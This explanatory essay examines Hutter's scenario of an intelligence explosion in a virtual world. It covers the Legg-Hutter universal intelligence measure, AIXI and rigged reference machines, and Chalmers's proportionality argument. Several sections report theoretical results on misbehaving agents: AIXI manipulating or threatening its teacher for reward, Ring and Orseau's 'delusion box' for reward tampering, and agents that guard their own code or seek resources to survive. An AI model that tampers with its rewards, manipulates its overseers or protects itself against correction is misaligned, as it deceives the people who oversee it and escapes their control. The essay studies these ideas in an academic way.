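Deciding whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence would settle the verbal part of Hutter's puzzle. If it does count, a speed explosion is by definition an intelligence explosion, whether or not anybody notices it. If only better algorithms count, an intelligence explosion depends on whether the inhabitants discover better ways to think. If two people agree on what the instant team could do, but one calls it superintelligent and the other calls it extremely fast, they have no factual dispute.

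Some improvements are hard to attribute to either speed or intelligence. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with the amount of computation, so researchers can divide the credit between hardware and algorithm in more than one way.

Some stipulations are also better than others. Chalmers requires a measure of intelligence to stay reasonably close to intuitive judgement, and a measure that rewarded raw speed would make Vinge's accelerated dog a superintelligence. A more plausible measure would count speed only by what it lets a mind achieve in a given time, which would give the instant team a very high score but not the dog. Even by this measure, a speed explosion need not bring an intelligence explosion, because a model on the flat part of its curve would gain nothing from running faster.

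## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Intelligence can't explode if its upper limit is just above the level where it starts. Hutter has a special reason to take this possibility seriously, because the intelligence measure he and Legg proposed has a maximum score.

### How the score works

The measure, set out in *Universal Intelligence*, is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

As before, π is the agent's rule for choosing actions and μ is the environment's rule for supplying observations and rewards. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference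 machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), so an environment that takes ten bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes twenty.

One example has only two actions, up and down. In cycle *k* the environment gives a reward of 2^(−*k*) if the agent's last two actions differed, and nothing otherwise. An agent that alternates from the start collects 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. An agent that acts at random gets half as much on average. One that performs the same action nine times before alternating collects only about 0.001, because it missed the large early rewards.

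Learning in fewer cycles raises the score, but computing faster has no effect on it because the formula doesn't include seconds or operations.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. Preferring simplicity can fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, offers them one at a time, and shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Saying yes is still the intelligent choice after receiving twelve notes that way. Υ is an average over environments, so one such disaster hardly affects it.

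Specialized agents score badly. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, perfect chess alone adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to an agent's score. A general skill adds far more because it helps in many environments.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind these weights. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, though, because a finite total cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments.

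### AIXI at the top of the scale

Working backwards from this formula gives AIXI. It uses the same weights as Υ and maximises the same expected total reward, so no agent can score higher. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent has the maximum score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best possible use of the weights as starting probabilities.

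Even AIXI scores below 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the environments include a "heaven" that always gives the full reward and a "hell" that never gives any, and no agent can do well in hell. The lowest possible score is above 0, because even an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible gets the full reward in heaven. Scoring that badly is as hard as scoring well, since the agent must understand its environment just as thoroughly to avoid rewards.

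No program can implement AIXI, because finding the shortest description of an environment requires determining which of the shorter programs ever produce an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in general.

Programs can, however, come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter prove this with a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to some cycle. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less. If each cycle counts 5% less than the one before, the cycles after the ninetieth carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a table for ninety cycles guarantees a score within 0.01 of AIXI's. The table is finite, so a program that contains it exists in the mathematical sense. But even if the agent receives only one byte of information per cycle, the table has about 10²¹⁴ entries, and there is no general method for filling them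 in.

It follows that there is no best program, since another always scores higher. But the improvements can't add up to more than the remaining gap between a program's score and AIXI's, so a society could keep becoming more intelligent forever while its total gain stayed small.

A near-perfect agent might also be just an enormous lookup table, which many people would hesitate to call intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent works inside if it can solve a huge range of problems. They also know of no theorem that puts a lower ceiling on machines that engineers could build. If someone proved such a theorem and people scored above the ceiling, human thought would have to include something that no computer can do.

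### Tic-tac-toe, chess and Go

Hutter illustrates the idea of a limit with virtual worlds that contain nothing but a game. In a world of tic-tac-toe, the goal is to win or at least not lose, and children can find perfect strategies. Once the inhabitants have learned one, a speed explosion lets them play more games per second but can't make them play any better.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best move for each side. Programmers know how to write a program that does this, but it would take far too long to run. The inhabitants of a chess world could therefore keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it.

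The limit may be physically reachable, though. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At one operation per position, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter could check them all in about fourteen hours. It couldn't store the results, but at one atom per position, storing them would take less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass. Solving chess might also require only a small fraction of the positions, as solving draughts did in 2007. Hutter allows that the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and people can design games even harder than Go.

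These worlds are unusual because everyone agrees on the goal and on what counts as reaching it. The real world is far richer. Hutter thinks intelligence there may have no upper limit, although he finds it hard to make the argument rigorous.

### Rescaling the limit away

Suppose that *I* measures skill at chess, that perfect play has *I* = 1, and that the best program at time *t* has *I* = *t*. Progress is steady and stops at *t* = 1. Hutter then measures the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*):

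| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) | Logarithm (base 10) of 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 |

The new number grows without bound as *t* approaches 1, which makes it a singularity in Hutter's strict sense. But the programs play exactly as before, and Hutter doubts that a real intelligence explosion has taken place. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at *t* + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at *t*.

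Chalmers noticed the reverse problem, that a logarithmic scale can turn explosive growth into slower growth. Both transformations keep the agents in the same order. A measure that only ranks agents therefore can't show whether intelligence has exploded, because an explosion depends on how much their intelligence differs.

Temperature once posed a similar problem. Liquids expand differently as they warm, so two thermometers containing different liquids can both show that one room is hotter than another but give different values for the difference. Physicists settled on absolute temperature because it appears in simple laws. For example, the maximum efficiency of an engine running between a hot and a cold reservoir is 1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot. A scale of intelligence could be justified in the same way if it gave simple predictions of what agents achieve.

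Which scale of intelligence is more informative may depend on the task. If an agent plays a single game for money and *I* is its chance of winning, its expected winnings are proportional to *I*, and an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 adds very little. If *I* is instead the chance of completing one step of a project without a mistake, and all 1,000 steps have to succeed, the project succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts at 0.99 and 37% of the time at 0.999. In this case 1/(1 − *I*) is more informative, because it is the average number of steps up to and including the first mistake.

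In some tasks, the upper limit comes from the scale used to score them. There is no highest number of digits of π that an agent could compute. One could still score an agent that computes *n* digits as *I* = *n*/(*n* + 1), which never reaches 1. Hutter's formula would turn this score back into *n* + 1, which has no upper limit. Υ similarly has an upper limit whatever minds are able to do, because Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1. They do this so that the totals stay finite without a separate rule for discounting later rewards.

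Υ also fits badly with Chalmers's suggestion that superintelligence might mean a hundred times human intelligence. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent that acts at random scores ½. No agent can reach 1, so with those weights none could be twice as intelligent as the random one. Superintelligence would then be arithmetically impossible, so Chalmers probably does not mean ratios of Υ.

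### How much room there is above people

Hutter sees two ways something like an intelligence explosion could happen even if intelligence has an upper limit. The simpler one is that the limit may be far above human intelligence. Outsiders would then effectively experience an explosion, at least while they could recognise what was happening.

Nobody knows a human's Υ. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that Υ is only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about complex ones. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

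Hutter also considers the opposite possibility, that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals. He doubts this but cannot rule it out. Behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given the right goal. However, this evidence is weak, because almost any behaviour can be made to look optimal by choosing the goal afterwards.

Chalmers would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation allows. He notes that McDermott, who doubts that AI++ is possible, agrees that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible. This seems right, since the first species to build a civilisation probably had little more intelligence than it needed to do so. Machines also play chess far better than any person, so people are not near the limit in that game. These arguments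 don't show how much improvement is still possible, and there may be room for a lot in some tasks and hardly any in others.

Hutter also suggests that tiny differences near the limit could have enormous effects. In a society whose members are all close to AIXI, a slight advantage on the Υ scale might decide who survives and who gets to transform the universe. He compares this with sport, where a split second decides who wins, though he calls the analogy weak.

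Compounding makes the idea more plausible. If two agents start with equal resources and one agent's resources grow 0.1% faster in every round, that agent will have about 22,000 times as much as its rival after 10,000 rounds. The leading agent is still only slightly better at each decision. Its power has exploded, and outsiders might well notice, but it would be misleading to call this an explosion of intelligence.

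### The choice of reference machine

The weights in Υ depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For Kolmogorov complexity, this usually matters little. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

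Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be with an environment where the first action leads permanently to either heaven or hell. A legitimate set of weights can give this environment 99.9% of the total and distribute the remaining 0.1% in the usual way. Every agent that makes the right first choice then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it acts afterwards. If an AIXI designed for the usual weights chooses wrongly, it is one of the least intelligent agents on this scale.

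They also prove that every program, however stupid, gets almost the highest possible score on some machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as an agent does what the chosen program would do, and gives the agent no further reward once it does anything else. If this environment has enough weight, no agent can score much higher than the chosen program, even if that program does nothing.

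Such a machine can be very similar to an ordinary one. In one version of the construction, the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Ten bits are negligible in a description a million bits long, but in Υ they can divide an environment's weight by about a thousand.

Intelligence still has an upper limit, because Υ has a maximum below 1 on every reference machine, but the choice of machine changes which agents come near it. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, then Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that, for any given person, there is a machine on which that person scores almost as high as possible. People's position on the Υ scale is therefore undefined until someone chooses a machine.

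Leike and Hutter call their rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Markus Müller tried to base one on how easily universal machines can simulate each other, and found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist. One could require short translations to and from a trusted machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their examples don't show that scores differ much between the machines people would seriously propose. If later inhabitants of a virtual world scored far above earlier ones on all of those machines, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the result because a rigged machine reversed the ranking.

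Even with a sensible machine, the best agent on average need not be the best in a particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with prior knowledge of Earth would do better there than AIXI, which must start by considering every computable world. A passenger would be safer in a car with specialised driving software than in one driven by AIXI. The inhabitants of a single virtual world could become better at living in it than a newly started AIXI, while remaining far below AIXI on the Υ scale.

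### Measures that count time and memory

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency an important aim for engineers but not part of what intelligence means.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a test meant to work in practice for anything from an animal to a future machine, whether very slow or very fast. The examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test gives complex environments more weight than Υ does. It has four versions, two of which take time into account.

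On a timed intelligence test, a sped-up agent can score higher if the examiner has not sped up too. A speed explosion could then look like a rise in intelligence from outside the virtual world. But if the examiner is inside the virtual world and speeds up with everyone else, the agent's score stays the same.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) raise the more basic objection that Υ ignores computation, so an actual agent designed to maximise it would calculate forever and never act. They combine Υ with bounded optimality, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell proposed in 1995. Russell asked which program would do best on a given computer if it had to act on schedule, say every hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action in time, the computer performs a default action.

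In the combined measure, an agent gets a fixed number of computation steps for each exchange with its environment, and a fixed amount of memory for its code and data. Each pair of limits has a best program, and a computer can run it, unlike AIXI. Raising the limits can't lower the best possible score, since any program that fits within the old limits also fits within the new ones. Better hardware can therefore raise the best possible score for the virtual world's inhabitants, though they still have to find programs that make use of it. A uniform speed-up doesn't change that score, because the number of steps per exchange stays the same.

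Orseau and Ring then drop the assumption that the agent's computer is separate from its world. In their final version, the environment computes the agent, as the physical world does for a brain. The agent can never have more computing power or memory than its environment can offer, but its actions may improve the hardware that runs it. This resembles Hutter's scenario, where insiders design chips for factories to build. AIXI can't represent the possibility that its actions could improve its own hardware, because its theory places it outside the world it acts on.

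But an agent that is part of its world faces new difficulties. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their own future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one logical model, a naively designed agent can reason its way into putting off an important task forever.

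### Scales without a top

Other researchers have proposed intelligence scales with no upper limit. In 2011 Bill Hibbard suggested arranging environments in levels of increasing difficulty and scoring an agent by the hardest level it can pass. Samuel Alexander later developed variants based on a guessing game, in which the agent tries to predict the next move of an opponent trying to be unpredictable. An agent ranks higher if it can defeat opponents whose computations grow faster.

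No program can win this game against every opponent, because for any predictor, someone can write an opponent that runs a copy of it and does the opposite of what it predicts. The opponent needs a little more computation than the predictor. A predictor with even more computation may be able to defeat that opponent, but someone can then write another opponent that beats the new predictor.

On such a scale, intelligence could rise without limit, so the objection from a maximum score no longer applies. But the scale doesn't show that an explosion would happen. Reaching higher levels requires more and more computation, and progress would stop if the hardware stopped improving. The level numbers also don't measure how far apart the levels are. Going from level 10 to level 11 could be a trivial improvement or an enormous one, depending on how the designer arranged the levels, so this scale also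 has the problem of rescaling.

Even if the scale of intelligence has no upper end, a computer with a fixed amount of memory has a limit. A machine with *N* bits of memory can be in only 2^*N* states, so it can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others. For Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer, *N* is about 10³¹. The best program for that machine might be vastly more intelligent than a person, but the inhabitants of a virtual world running on it could not improve beyond that program without more matter.

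### Dennett's objection

According to Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise, including these scales, will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure.

Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure at least captures something people care about, so it would matter enormously if machines far surpassed humans on it, even if it missed other kinds of intelligence. He adds that the argument for an explosion may also work with a less human-centred measure that people did not devise, and that Dennett gives no reason to reject any of the argument's premises.

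Legg and Hutter would say that their measure, Υ, already isn't anthropocentric, since it refers only to computation, rewards and simplicity. But Leike and Hutter's results strengthen Dennett's case. Human judgement enters through the choice of reference machine, because people would probably reject any machine that ranked a program that does nothing above Einstein.

Chalmers's answer still works for his own question. People could openly choose a measure that gives most weight to science, engineering and other abilities they value, and then ask whether those abilities would explode. The answer helps less with Hutter's question about what the inhabitants would experience, because they might reach the top of the human scale and keep improving at things no human had thought to include.

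## What the inhabitants would become

Hutter thinks competition would push the inhabitants of the virtual world towards AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ. If he is right, mathematicians can study the society at the end of an intelligence explosion before anyone has built it.

### The selection argument

The designers of the first inhabitants could give them any goals they liked. Hutter expects this choice to matter less and less, because the inhabitants will build successors and people will lose control over what those successors want. From there his argument runs:

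1. Inhabitants who are free to act compete for computing resources, which are always scarce.
2. Those who seek more resources tend to get more, and they spread.
3. The others die out, until nearly everyone is competing for resources.
4. Intelligence helps in this competition, so it keeps rising.
5. AIXI is the most intelligent agent, so the society approaches one of AIXIs, each as good as its computing power permits.

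Hutter doesn't expect constant war, because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides and economic competition has largely replaced them. He expects the inhabitants to show similar restraint whenever it pays. He thinks their world would be neither heaven nor hell, with winners who enjoy the struggle and losers who hate it.

Computing capacity would probably stay scarce as long as anyone may copy herself. Suppose the hardware's capacity doubles every two subjective years, while one family of copies doubles every subjective month. In two subjective years the family would grow nearly seventeen-million-fold, enough to fill any computer the factories could deliver.

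Competition need not produce inhabitants who want computing power for its own sake. An inhabitant who wants to compose music may compete just as hard if she sees that more computing power now will let her compose more later. Selection acts on what inhabitants do, so it removes those who stop to compose. If the competition never ends, those who put off composing until it does will never compose.

The losers might survive for a long time, though this seems less likely inside the virtual world than outside it. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that farmers quickly displaced foragers from land they could farm, but that industry has left most farming in place because industry needs little land. He was thinking of people outside the virtual world. The losers inside it are more like the foragers, because everyone there needs the same resource.

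The link between competition and intelligence is weaker. Hutter observes that bacteria are very successful at surviving and replicating without being intelligent. He also cites research finding that more intelligent people today tend to have more economic success but fewer children. If a large mind uses a million times as much computing power as a simple program that only copies itself, it must obtain a million times as much to keep its share. Competition therefore raises intelligence only while the extra intelligence brings in at least as much computing power as it uses. Hutter assumes that computing power per inhabitant keeps growing, but a family could use new hardware for more members instead of better minds.

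Even if intelligence helps the inhabitants compete, general intelligence may not, because they compete in only one world. Hutter expects designed minds to fill economic niches, as human specialists do, and predicts an explosion in the diversity of minds. This prediction fits poorly with a society of agents close to AIXI, because a specialist can dominate its niche with a very low Υ.

Finally, the argument assumes that inhabitants are free to compete. Hutter describes two worlds where they are not. In one, a world government keeps the peace by quickly removing violators, with a great loss of privacy and freedom. The other contains a single mind from the start, so it has no rivals. Hutter thinks such worlds could be more peaceful and would need a different definition of intelligence, and he sets them aside. A government can stop the competition by rationing copying, and it might be very hard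 to overthrow if it can read every inhabitant's code. But if several virtual worlds competed for matter outside, selection could resume among the worlds. Hutter leaves open whether anyone can beat evolutionary forces.

### A society that mathematicians can study

Nobody can prove theorems about uploads, because nobody has a complete description of a human mind. AIXI, however, has an exact definition, so its behavior in a given world is a mathematical question. Hutter lists about a dozen such questions, some with informal answers. He thinks AIXI would probably listen to a teacher, but would also manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. It would have descendants if it believed they served its goals. He wonders whether immortality would make it lazy.

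AIXI's behaviour also depends on its starting beliefs. The weights that Leike and Hutter rigged to put any chosen program near the top of the Υ scale, which they call a dogmatic prior, also make AIXI itself act like that program, because deviating would risk a hell without reward. AIXI deviates only if it expects so little reward from following the program that it has almost nothing to lose. An outsider who learned that the inhabitants had become AIXIs would therefore know little about their conduct without also knowing their starting beliefs.

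### Whether AIXI would tamper with its rewards

Hutter doubted that AIXI would "take drugs", meaning hack its own reward system, because it would die and so collect little reward in the long run. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which Hutter's essay cites, reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper's agent, closely modelled on AIXI, has a "delusion box" that can alter observations and rewards before they reach the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which it can set to always report the maximum reward, 1.

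Suppose the agent believes with probability *P* that the box exists, and expects an average reward *r* if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *P*. Leaving it alone is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), a figure that generously assumes full reward wherever there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If it expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure.

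Unlike a human addict, this agent can still reason and receive information about the world, so the drug does it no harm. But nothing in this version can kill the agent. Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. A reward-maximising agent that knows its world behaves exactly like an agent that cares only about survival, because it gets full reward as long as its code stays intact. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

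So Hutter was right that the danger of death matters to such an agent. The danger gives it a reason to protect itself, but not to leave its rewards alone unless tampering with them is dangerous. In Hutter's competitive society, an agent addicted to tampering would still want enough computing power to keep rivals away. Once safe, it would have little reason to spread, and families that kept spreading might crowd it out.

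### Whether AIXI would end its own existence

Hutter thought AIXI would probably kill itself if it had been raised to expect heaven, but not if it had been raised to expect hell. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death without an afterlife, as a state in which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. AIXI's existing theory can represent this because some of the programs AIXI considers may stop producing output, so the probabilities they give to all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The shortfall can be treated as the probability of death, which would be 3% if the total were 0.97.

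A reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If an agent knows its world and never gets a negative reward, it avoids certain death whenever it can expect a positive reward by staying alive. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent prefers. But if this makes every reward negative, death still gives 0 and becomes the best outcome available, so the agent kills itself at the first opportunity.

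Neither result depends on a belief about heaven or hell. Hutter's earlier answer can still hold for an agent that expects something after death, but if the agent expects nothing, its decision depends on where its designer put the zero point.

AIXI itself doesn't know which world it is in, and surviving makes it underestimate the danger. Suppose every cycle carries a 1% risk of death. Each time AIXI survives, it gives slightly more weight to a world that is otherwise the same but perfectly safe. After 1,000 cycles, the odds have moved towards the safe world by a factor of about 23,000, although only about one agent in 23,000 lives that long. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true world is computable, AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it actually follows goes to zero, however high the real danger is. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff,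 would be fatal. AIXI can't learn from its own death, and watching its neighbours die would not help in the long run, because a world where everyone else can die but AIXI can't is computable too.

### Whether curiosity would kill it

Hutter offered only a "maybe" on curiosity, and wondered whether AIXI would need extra rewards to be curious enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. (An agent in a trap meets this standard if nobody could escape.) The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's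 reach, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

The proof relies on the fact that, however often the agent has tried a course of action, some computable world matches everything it has seen and gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that must do well in that world too has to try again. When that fails, the same reasoning applies, so the agent repeats every course of action without end. If one of them has at least probability *ε* of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which goes to zero.

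The theorem does not cover AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the change never comes. Early on, trying the second action is worth giving up 0.5 for one step. After a failed try at step 100, a Bayesian agent is 99% sure that the change will never come, and it never tries again. If the change comes at step 200, the agent misses the higher reward forever. AIXI can therefore avoid being destroyed by its own exploration, but only because it sometimes stops exploring too soon.

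### Several AIXIs together

These results concern a single agent, while Hutter predicts a society. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI. If two AIXIs shared a world, that world would therefore not be among those either one considers. The standard proof that AIXI learns to predict its world doesn't apply in this case, because it requires the true world to be among those AIXI considers.

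Game theorists call a version of this the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn by Bayes's rule come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Their result requires each player to give some probability to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who consider every strategy in it. If two players try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other's simulation of them, and neither ever finishes.

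In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this regress with an imagined "reflective oracle". Players can ask it whether a program will produce a certain output with more than a certain probability, even if that program also consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program might ask whether it is itself more likely to choose heads than tails, then choose tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program chooses heads half the time, which is exactly the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random.

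*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used such oracles to give the first general solution, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) filled gaps in it. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who consider the whole set. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayesian players end up close to a Nash equilibrium. If they know neither the game nor that other players exist, the result requires agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent occasionally picks a possible world at random, favouring the likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The probability that each agent's strategy is almost the best reply to the others then approaches 1. A computer can approximate these strategies better and better,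 but it cannot determine how close an approximation is.

According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling is also one of the exploration methods that leave an agent destroyed or incapacitated. In a virtual world where mistakes can be fatal, some players may satisfy the convergence theorem only because they are trapped and have no better reply left.

Hutter also asked whether AIXIs would be egoists or friends, which the theorems don't settle. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a repeated version where every available strategy answers a defection by defecting forever. How long the players cooperate depends on when each expects the other to stop, and therefore on their starting beliefs.

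*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, drops the separation between the agent and its world. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and each treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can then both cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, whereas under classical game theory both would defect. The agents' preference for simple explanations encourages this reasoning, because a world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of dissimilar ones.

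Hutter's virtual world would be full of copies, so this result may matter more there than in human society. Large families of copies could cooperate without a ruler and outcompete loners. This depends on whether an agent has a reason to cooperate when its choice reveals what a copy will do but doesn't cause it. It does under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also converge only on what is best according to their own beliefs, which could exaggerate how alike the agents are.

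### The value of a life that can be copied

Hutter expects individual lives to lose value long before any society of AIXIs exists, because copying a software person will be as cheap as copying any other software unless copy protection or copyright law prevents it. He argues that people value life partly because it takes so much work to replace. Printing made the information in handwritten books cheaper, and players risk lives freely in a game they can restart. Someone with a backup from yesterday might try a deadly sport, since she would lose a day at most. Hanson had also argued that life is valued less when it is cheap.

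Employers would plausibly value individuals less, since they would pay little for a worker they could copy. Hutter expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him does the same research almost for free. It is less clear that the inhabitants would care less about their own survival. Someone who is backed up every day risks losing only a day, so her reaction to a threat to all her copies would be a better test of how much she values her life. Selection could still make individuals willing to die if it favoured whole families of copies, as it has made worker bees ready to die for the hive.

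Hutter goes further and says it "may be ethically acceptable" to freeze, duplicate, slow down, modify or even kill AIs if they are abundant or have backups. This moral claim doesn't follow from the prediction. People have often placed little value on other people's lives, and they were wrong to. Killing someone also isn't more acceptable if they have an identical twin. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that some possible AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans. Its argument extends to beings who live entirely in a simulated world, if they don't differ from people in any morally relevant way.

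Hutter's claim is harder to defend because he believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on neurons or software. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, writes that if the AIs in a simulation are conscious, switching it off would be "a form of genocide", and suggests that people could slow it down instead. The inhabitants would not notice, and even if they were frozen, they would lose no experience as long as somebody later restarted them. Deleting a mind that has a recent backup destroys only what it has lived through since the backup, but deleting its last copy ends a life, however many other minds are still running.

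## Whether each generation can design a better one

Getting from uploaded humans to a society of near-perfect agents would take many rounds of redesign. Hutter assumes that each round succeeds, whereas Chalmers tried to show that it would, using an argument that depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability rises at least in proportion to intelligence. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of his 26 commentators had concentrated on it.

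### Chalmers's induction

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, human or machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. Each later AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that exceeds its creator by at least δ. The argument then runs:

1. If AI+ exists, AI₁ exists.
2. If AIₙ exists, then AIₙ₊₁ will exist too, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.
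4. So if AI+ exists, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second relies on the proportionality thesis. AI₀ could create something that exceeded it by δ. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so by the thesis it is also a better designer, good enough to create something that exceeds AI₁ by δ. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each later system.

The third premise depends on how δ is measured. Suppose that AI₀ has an intelligence of 1, AI₁ has 1.1, and superintelligence starts at 100. Reaching 100 takes 990 generations if δ is a fixed amount of 0.1, but only 49 if δ is a ratio, with each generation 10% more intelligent than the last. Chalmers suggests a ratio, which ensures that the steps eventually add up to a large gain.

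Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system, whose members can keep building better systems of the same kind until they reach superintelligence. That would take twelve generations if each improved on the last by 50%, or seven if each was twice as good as the last. In principle, the process could start below the human level if someone built a simple system that was good at improving itself.

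### Gains that shrink

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this halving with constant gains and with gains that shrink more slowly, as 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%).

| Generation | Constant 10% | Each gain half the last | 10% divided by *n* |
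|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Upper limit | None | 1.21 | None |

When each gain is half the previous one, intelligence levels off about 21% above the start, and most of the rise comes in the first three generations. In the last column, intelligence grows without limit, but it takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100 times its starting level. At one generation per second, that is about 140 times the age of the universe. So even a proof that intelligence can rise without limit would not show that it would explode.

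*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that AI research has mostly had diminishing returns, with easy progress at first and great difficulty later. It adds that the difficulty may come from the subject matter as well as the designer. The problems that a more intelligent system must solve may get harder faster than the system improves, an effect that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake".

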